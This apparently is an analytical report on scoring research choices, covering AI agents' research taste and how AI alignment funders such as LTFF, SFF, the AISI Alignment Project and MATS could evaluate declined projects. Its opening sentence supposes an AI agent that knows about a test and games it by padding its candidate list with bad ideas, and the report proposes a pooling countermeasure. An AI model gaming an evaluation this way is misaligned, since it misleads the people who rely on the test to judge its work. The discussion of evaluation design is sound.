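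An agent that knew about the test could cheat by filling its list with bad ideas, which would make its favourite look good by comparison. The evaluator can prevent this by having several models propose candidates and asking each to choose from the combined list, which also makes their hit rates and regret comparable. Pooling the candidates removes the advantage of an agent that proposes better ideas, so a developer would want to report the quality of the proposals separately.

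### Where the protocol fails

The protocol needs cheap, quick experiments with results that someone can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has none of these features. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's main question, six days and $3,000 of model credits. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's write-ups and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

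Running the rejected options there would mean paying for whole projects. Running four passed-over directions for each question would cost another $12,000 in credits and take more of the authors' time, since only they know the question well enough to grade the results. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might prefer their own approach. For a clinical trial or the training of a leading AI model, running even one rejected candidate may be infeasible.

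Small trials can't always replace full experiments, because a weak test may reject a good idea. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied proposed directions much like those of the original authors, but abandoned their hypotheses after testing them on small datasets that they had made up or assembled by hand. Each gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours, and both finished with less than half of their credits spent. A log would include the dropped ideas, but repeating the same weak tests would seem to confirm that the agents were right to drop them. Small trials can also make a bad idea look good, since, as Si and colleagues point out, an idea that works at a small scale may not work at a larger one.

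The executor's skill can also distort the comparison. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for the maths task, 84% of them ran successfully, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them. In *rTaste*, the auditors judged 18% of the experiments implemented by Claude Opus 5.5 to be unsound, compared with 3% of those implemented by GPT-6.1 Sol. If the executor fails more often on ambitious ideas, an agent that prefers easy ones will seem to have better taste. The evaluator should report failures separately from poor results and have a second executor retry anything that fails.

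Some research has no agreed measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn tried four of their problems without telling the models how the results would be scored, and Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. Without an agreed measure, the evaluator has to rely on graders, and the limits on reviewers' reliability apply to the rejected experiments as they do to grant proposals.

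A single run also undervalues an experiment that is useful mainly for the work it leads to. The agent follows up its own choices, while the executor runs each rejected candidate only once. The evaluator could let a copy of the agent continue from a few of the rejected candidates, though this would take several times as much compute. Running rejected candidates can't reveal ideas the agent never listed, and those may matter most. In *rTaste*, only about 5% of the experiments opened a direction that their paper had merely suggested.

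## How alignment funders could score their choices

The experiments an AI agent rejects cost a few dollars each, so an evaluator can run them. Funders of AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, can't afford to do the same with the projects they decline. The Long-Term Future Fund spent about $43,000 on its average grant, and a British government programme spends more than ten times that. These funders need cheaper ways to find out which good projects they declined.

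### Who funds alignment research

MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement for MATS research fellows with a team at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Staff there investigate grants, process incoming proposals, interview outside experts, and write up possible projects by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. In January 2026 the funder closed its open call for AI governance proposals, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* explains that staff will spend more of their time looking for gaps themselves. They may find better projects that way, but their choices will be harder to score, because an idea that someone drops after a phone call leaves no application behind.

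The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to EA Funds, which ran it. Its managers mostly worked on AI safety themselves and made grants part-time. In 2019 they combined independent votes with discussion aimed at consensus, according to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019). When they stepped down, they closed the fund instead of handing over its name, because its track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Its successor has a new full-time team and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

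The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds, not all of it for AI. It recruits evaluators, called recommenders, for each round, and had 12 in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Each recommender states how valuable it would be to give each application more money. Software then simulates how the grants would change if the donor delegated more of the decision to one recommender or another, as the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes.

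The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which has £27 million in total, works more like a research council. Its first round drew more than 800 applications, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. It helped those applicants improve their plans, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60. About 700 of the 740 or so rejections therefore came before anyone had seen a full proposal. The institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, according to its *The Alignment Project*.

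### Reviews of past grants

Public reviews of funding choices are rare and cover only the projects that got money. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched online for the results of 23 grants the fund had made at least two years earlier.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
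| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met expectations, and the share would be 74% if all six grants with unknown outcomes did too. Sempere at first took a lack of online results as a sign of failure, but some of those grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

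Sempere also had to infer the fund's expectations from its published reasons, which were sometimes opaque. A probability written down at the time would have removed that guesswork. It would also have shown whether a modest success rate reflected poor judgment or, as Sempere was inclined to think, the normal result of taking long shots.

One of the successes shows the difference between level and uplift. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and the average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from viewers, so some of the videos would probably have been made without the grant. Sempere noted this and still rated the grant a success.

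The blog Astral Codex Ten, which runs its own grants programme, has published one-year and three-year updates in the grantees' own words. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* warns that many grantees had not replied. Grantees with good news are probably more likely to reply.

No alignment funder seems to have published a follow-up of the applicants it declined. The Long-Term Future Fund had an unusually good opportunity to do this. In 2023 Asya Bergal, then its chair, wrote that the fund was unsure of its future income and had put on hold about the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar for funding. She expected the fund to pay for several of them later. Comparing the applicants it eventually funded with those it didn't would come close to a near-miss comparison, although the managers would presumably have picked the strongest first.

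### Whether alignment researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark, provides better evidence on judgment in this field. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals, and the study then tested whether AI models could predict their preferences. The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the programme's fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote and polished three new proposals for each of 45 questions, or 135 in all. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores.

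To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the pair that had not been in the same discussion. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

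The headline rise in agreement, from 53% to 68%, compares all preferences before discussion with only the strongly confident ones afterwards, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons. Across all preferences, discussion didn't raise agreement. This fits the results from mock NIH panels, where members of each panel came to agree more with each other while the panels moved further apart. A funder might still gain from asking reviewers how confident they are, but for most of the proposals here, researchers' preferences predicted their colleagues' preferences no better than chance.

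Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to classify recordings of the discussions, and attributed 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 9% to not knowing about earlier work and 6% to confusing text. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. A forecast could eventually settle a disagreement about facts, but not one about how much novelty is worth.

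To build the benchmark, the team kept pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence after discussion, and used each proposal in at most ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, and the other researchers' scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time.

These filters make the set much easier to judge than the applications a funder receives. Each researcher scored about 54 proposals on average, so there were roughly 14,000 cases in which one person had scored both proposals in a pair. Only 166 of them, about 1%, passed the filters on confidence and score difference.

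Dropping close pairs raises agreement even if nobody's judgment improves. Suppose two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.25, which is typical for grants. If the scores are jointly normal, the reviewers would agree on the better of two random proposals 58% of the time. If we keep only the pairs that the first reviewer scored two or more points apart, they would agree about two-thirds of the time. A funder can't discard the close cases, because it has to decide on proposals near the funding line.

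The 19 AI models that Baig and colleagues tested scored between 41% and 60%. Only the best, Claude Fable 5, beat chance by more than the margin of error, about ten percentage points. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which suggests that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. The models seem to have favored proposals that answered the question closely, despite instructions not to. When the team removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Most proposals a funder receives don't answer the same question, so the 69% may be the fairer guide. It still isn't quite comparable to the human figure of 77%, which comes from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, something the models couldn't do.

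Neither figure shows whether anyone picked better projects, because nobody has carried out the proposals. Each project is meant to last four months and use up to $15,000 of computing a month, so running all 50 proposals in the benchmark could cost $3 million before salaries. The 93 human-written proposals may offer a cheaper test. Fellows presumably pursued some and passed over others, and Anthropic could find out how each fared.

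### Predicting which applicants mentors will pick

MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so it chooses people more than projects. For its summer 2026 cohort, some mentors' research groups, called streams, tested applicants' research taste by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares 393 applicants' scores on this test with whether any stream later ranked them.

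The test had an AUC of 0.634 (95% confidence interval 0.570 to 0.694), where 0.5 is chance. Under the normal model, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between the test and the mentors' opinion. Streams ranked 47% of the applicants graders marked as exceeding expectations and 12% of those marked as below expectations.

The ordinary application score did about as well, at 0.624, and its correlation with the test was only 0.03, so the two should work better together. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* estimates that adding part of the test to the application score raises the AUC by about 0.05, though the confidence interval nearly reaches zero.

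The same analysis gives an example of range restriction. The application score had an AUC of 0.82 among all applicants to the empirical track but 0.68 among those who reached the final stage. The taste test covers only people who reached that stage and had applied to streams that used the test, so it might do better in an unfiltered pool.

However, a mentor's ranking is also an opinion given before the research. Mentors probably saw the test scores too, since they passed over most of the 24 high scorers whom graders had flagged for cheating with AI. If the scores influenced the rankings, some of the agreement between them is circular.

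MATS has more direct evidence on results for earlier cohorts, whose mentors rated the fellows during the programme. MATS (2026) concludes that application data explain at most about 25% of the variation in these ratings. The figures for the three cohorts were 8%, 34% and 26%, but each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows. With so few, a regression with around nine predictors would explain about 15% of the variation in pure noise, so the real figures are probably lower. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes fine ranking within the top fifth of applicants as "largely guesswork".

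MATS also found that a commercial coding test, CodeSignal, predicted admission but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings. MATS recommends giving the test less weight, which may be right, but selection alone could produce the same pattern. Anyone admitted with a poor coding score must have impressed the selectors with something else, so among those admitted, weaker coders may be stronger in other ways. MATS could check by admitting a few borderline applicants without looking at their coding scores.

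### What makes alignment grants hard to score

An alignment funder has few decisions to learn from. The Alignment Project made 60 grants, and Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. The people who choose projects also change often. The Survival and Flourishing Fund appoints new recommenders for each round, so a recommender may be gone before anyone knows how the chosen projects turned out.

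There is also no agreed measure of reduced risk. Researchers can count infections in a vaccine trial, but much alignment research concerns AI systems that don't exist yet. Baig and colleagues point out that such work often has no ground truth to check against. Evaluators could instead ask whether a project started, whether it finished, whether specialists think well of the result, and whether other researchers used it. The later questions matter more but take longer to answer, and none of the answers shows that the world became safer.

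Declined applicants often have other backers. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund referred two grants worth $120,000 to private funders, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had already received a small early payment called a speculation grant. Applicants whom the recommenders then decline have therefore usually received some money already, so comparing them with the winners measures only what the larger grant added.

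### A protocol for funders

Suppose an alignment fund receives 200 applications a year and makes 40 grants. It could score its choices as follows:

1. Before any discussion, each reviewer scores the application and writes down two probabilities: that the project will pass a preset test within two years with the grant, and that it will pass without it. The test might be that a blind panel rates the finished work as useful to other researchers.
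2. The fund logs every candidate, who read it, and why the fund declined it. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports declining good ideas because of conflicts of interest, a lack of money or a lack of time to evaluate them, and later success in those cases says nothing about the reviewers' taste.
3. A second panel, which hasn't seen the first panel's scores, scores a random 100 of the 200 applications.
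4. The fund backs the best 20 outright, draws lots for another 20 grants among the next 40 applications, and declines the remaining 140.
5. Two years later it follows up all 40 grants, the 20 applicants who lost the draw, and a random 40 of the 140 it declined. A panel that doesn't know who received money rates all the results together.

The difference between the reviewers' two probabilities estimates a grant's uplift in advance, which a single score can't do. The fund can later check only one of the two against each project's outcome, the forecast with the grant if it backed the project or the forecast without the grant if it declined.

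The second panel gives the quickest answer, within weeks. If the two panels' scores have a correlation of 0.5, a sample of 100 applications would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.63. A fund that found a correlation near zero would know its ranking was mostly noise before the funded projects produced any results.

Following up with declined applicants takes longer but fills the empty cells. If six of the 40 sampled projects turned out well, the fund would estimate that about 21 of the 140 did, with a 95% interval from 10 to 41. These projects succeeded without the fund's money, so the estimate doesn't measure the uplift from funding.

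The draw does measure uplift, and under the normal model a panel with a validity of 0.3 would still keep about 93% of its gain over a lottery. But with only 40 applications, 20 funded and 20 not, the fund has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which would put the average funded project ahead of 81% of the unfunded ones. With 400 borderline applications, half of them funded, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations.

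These figures assume that the panel rates results without error. If its ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the true differences have to be about 1.25 and 0.40 standard deviations. Funding from other sources increases the required difference further. If 40% of the losing applicants find equivalent money elsewhere, a true effect of 0.47 standard deviations would appear as 0.28.

Funders would need fewer projects to measure a simpler outcome, such as whether a project starts at all. In the French survey of hospital research, about 90% of funded projects started, compared with 40% of declined ones. Detecting a gap that large would take about 11 projects on each side, so funders might learn from a single year's draw whether grants determine if projects happen. Detecting the gap in publication, 54% compared with 24%, would take about 38 on each side. The French gaps partly reflect selection, so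 the effect of the money alone may be smaller and harder to detect.

The Alignment Project can't add a random draw to a finished round, but it could still have a second panel reread a random 100 of the 700 or so applications that missed the shortlist. If the panel wanted to shortlist five of them, that would suggest about 35 such cases among all 700, with an interval from roughly 11 to 79. The institute announced its grants in February 2026, so reviewers could also still write down forecasts before most of the results are in.

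### Costs and objections

The protocol would take about 950 hours of reviewers' time if three reviewers each spent five minutes on forecasts for every application, an hour on each second review and two hours on each set of results. At $100 an hour, that is $95,000, or between 5% and 6% of what the fund would spend on 40 grants of $43,000. For a programme that gives out £27 million, the same work would cost well under 1% of the grants.

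A more serious objection is that the answers may come too late. EA Funds cites an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will largely decide whether the field's organisations grow large enough in time. A fund that believes this has less reason to pay for evidence that arrives in 2029. The second review would still be worthwhile, as would short-range forecasts, such as whether a project will hire its first researcher within six months.

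Scores could also make recommenders too cautious. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest, but a recommender who knows that someone will count the failures may prefer safe projects. Recording forecasts reduces this problem, because one failure counts for little if the recommender gave the project a one in ten chance of success. But if a recommender backs 40 such projects and none succeeds, the forecasts were probably too optimistic, since accurate ones would produce that result only about 1.5% of the time.

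Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle in alignment than in most fields because the community is so small. Sempere kept the individual evaluations private, reasoning that a bad public review might hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and that a mistaken one would be worse. Some alignment projects are also too sensitive to list. A fund could instead publish totals and let a trusted outsider hold the records. MATS removed personal details from its data before the analysis and published the statistics, including some unflattering findings about its own process.

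Getting permission to review declined applications may be easier than funders assume. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already tells applicants that it may share their applications with other funders who want to evaluate their work retrospectively. Other funds could add a similar line to their forms, so reviewers wouldn't have to ask rejected applicants for permission.

A small community also makes blind review difficult. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000, about a fifth of the money in those rounds, because of possible conflicts of interest. A second panel of alignment researchers would know many of the applicants and could guess others from their plans. Reviewers from neighbouring fields would have fewer conflicts but would probably overlook more in the plans. A fund could use both kinds of reviewer and compare their scores.

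### Pooling across funders

A fund with 40 borderline applications a year would need ten years to collect 400. Ten such funds could collect that many in one year if they agreed on which outcomes to measure and how to run the draw.

A platform that could support this opened in 2026. *Lightcone Commons*, the announcement by its founder, Oliver Habryka, describes funding rounds every three months, with $15 million to $25 million expected in the first. The platform has imported live applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and two other sources. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them, and donors choose which evaluators to follow. Every round therefore produces several rankings of the same pool, which make up most of a selection record.

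The platform could also reveal results that a single funder never sees. Suppose two evaluators each recommend 20 projects, 12 of which are the same, and donors fund all 28. Each evaluator can then compare the eight projects that only it recommended with the eight that only the other did. With eight projects on each side, the comparison could detect only a difference of 1.4 standard deviations. After four years of quarterly rounds, with 128 on each side, it could detect a difference of about 0.35.

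Donors could use a comparison of pursued and passed-over projects to help decide which evaluators to follow. Habryka advises those who don't already trust an evaluator to spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates first. Donors who do this learn which evaluators argue well, but those evaluators may not be good at choosing projects.

For the rankings to be useful as data, the platform would have to save each evaluator's ranking before the evaluators debate applications with each other. Evaluators also don't have to read every application, so the platform would need a log of who read what to distinguish projects an evaluator passed over from projects they never opened.

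*Lightcone Commons* also has something like a score, but it measures agreement rather than results because it rewards people for anticipating what their colleagues will like. Some participants can make small grants immediately, and if the next round funds the same project, part of that money repays them. Habryka also encourages donors to give more to participants whose grants later evaluators rate highly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could measure agreement more directly, since the recommenders in all three tracks of its main round evaluate the same applications, although the tracks have different goals.

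Confidentiality may limit this kind of scoring. Zvi, one of the evaluators, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the only restriction on taking part is that participants must be trusted to keep the necessary confidences. Funders imported applications only with the applicants' consent, so the pool leaves out anyone who refused. The first round's evaluators, whose recommendations were due by 22 October 2026, could still attach forecasts to every project they ranked, including those that nobody funded.
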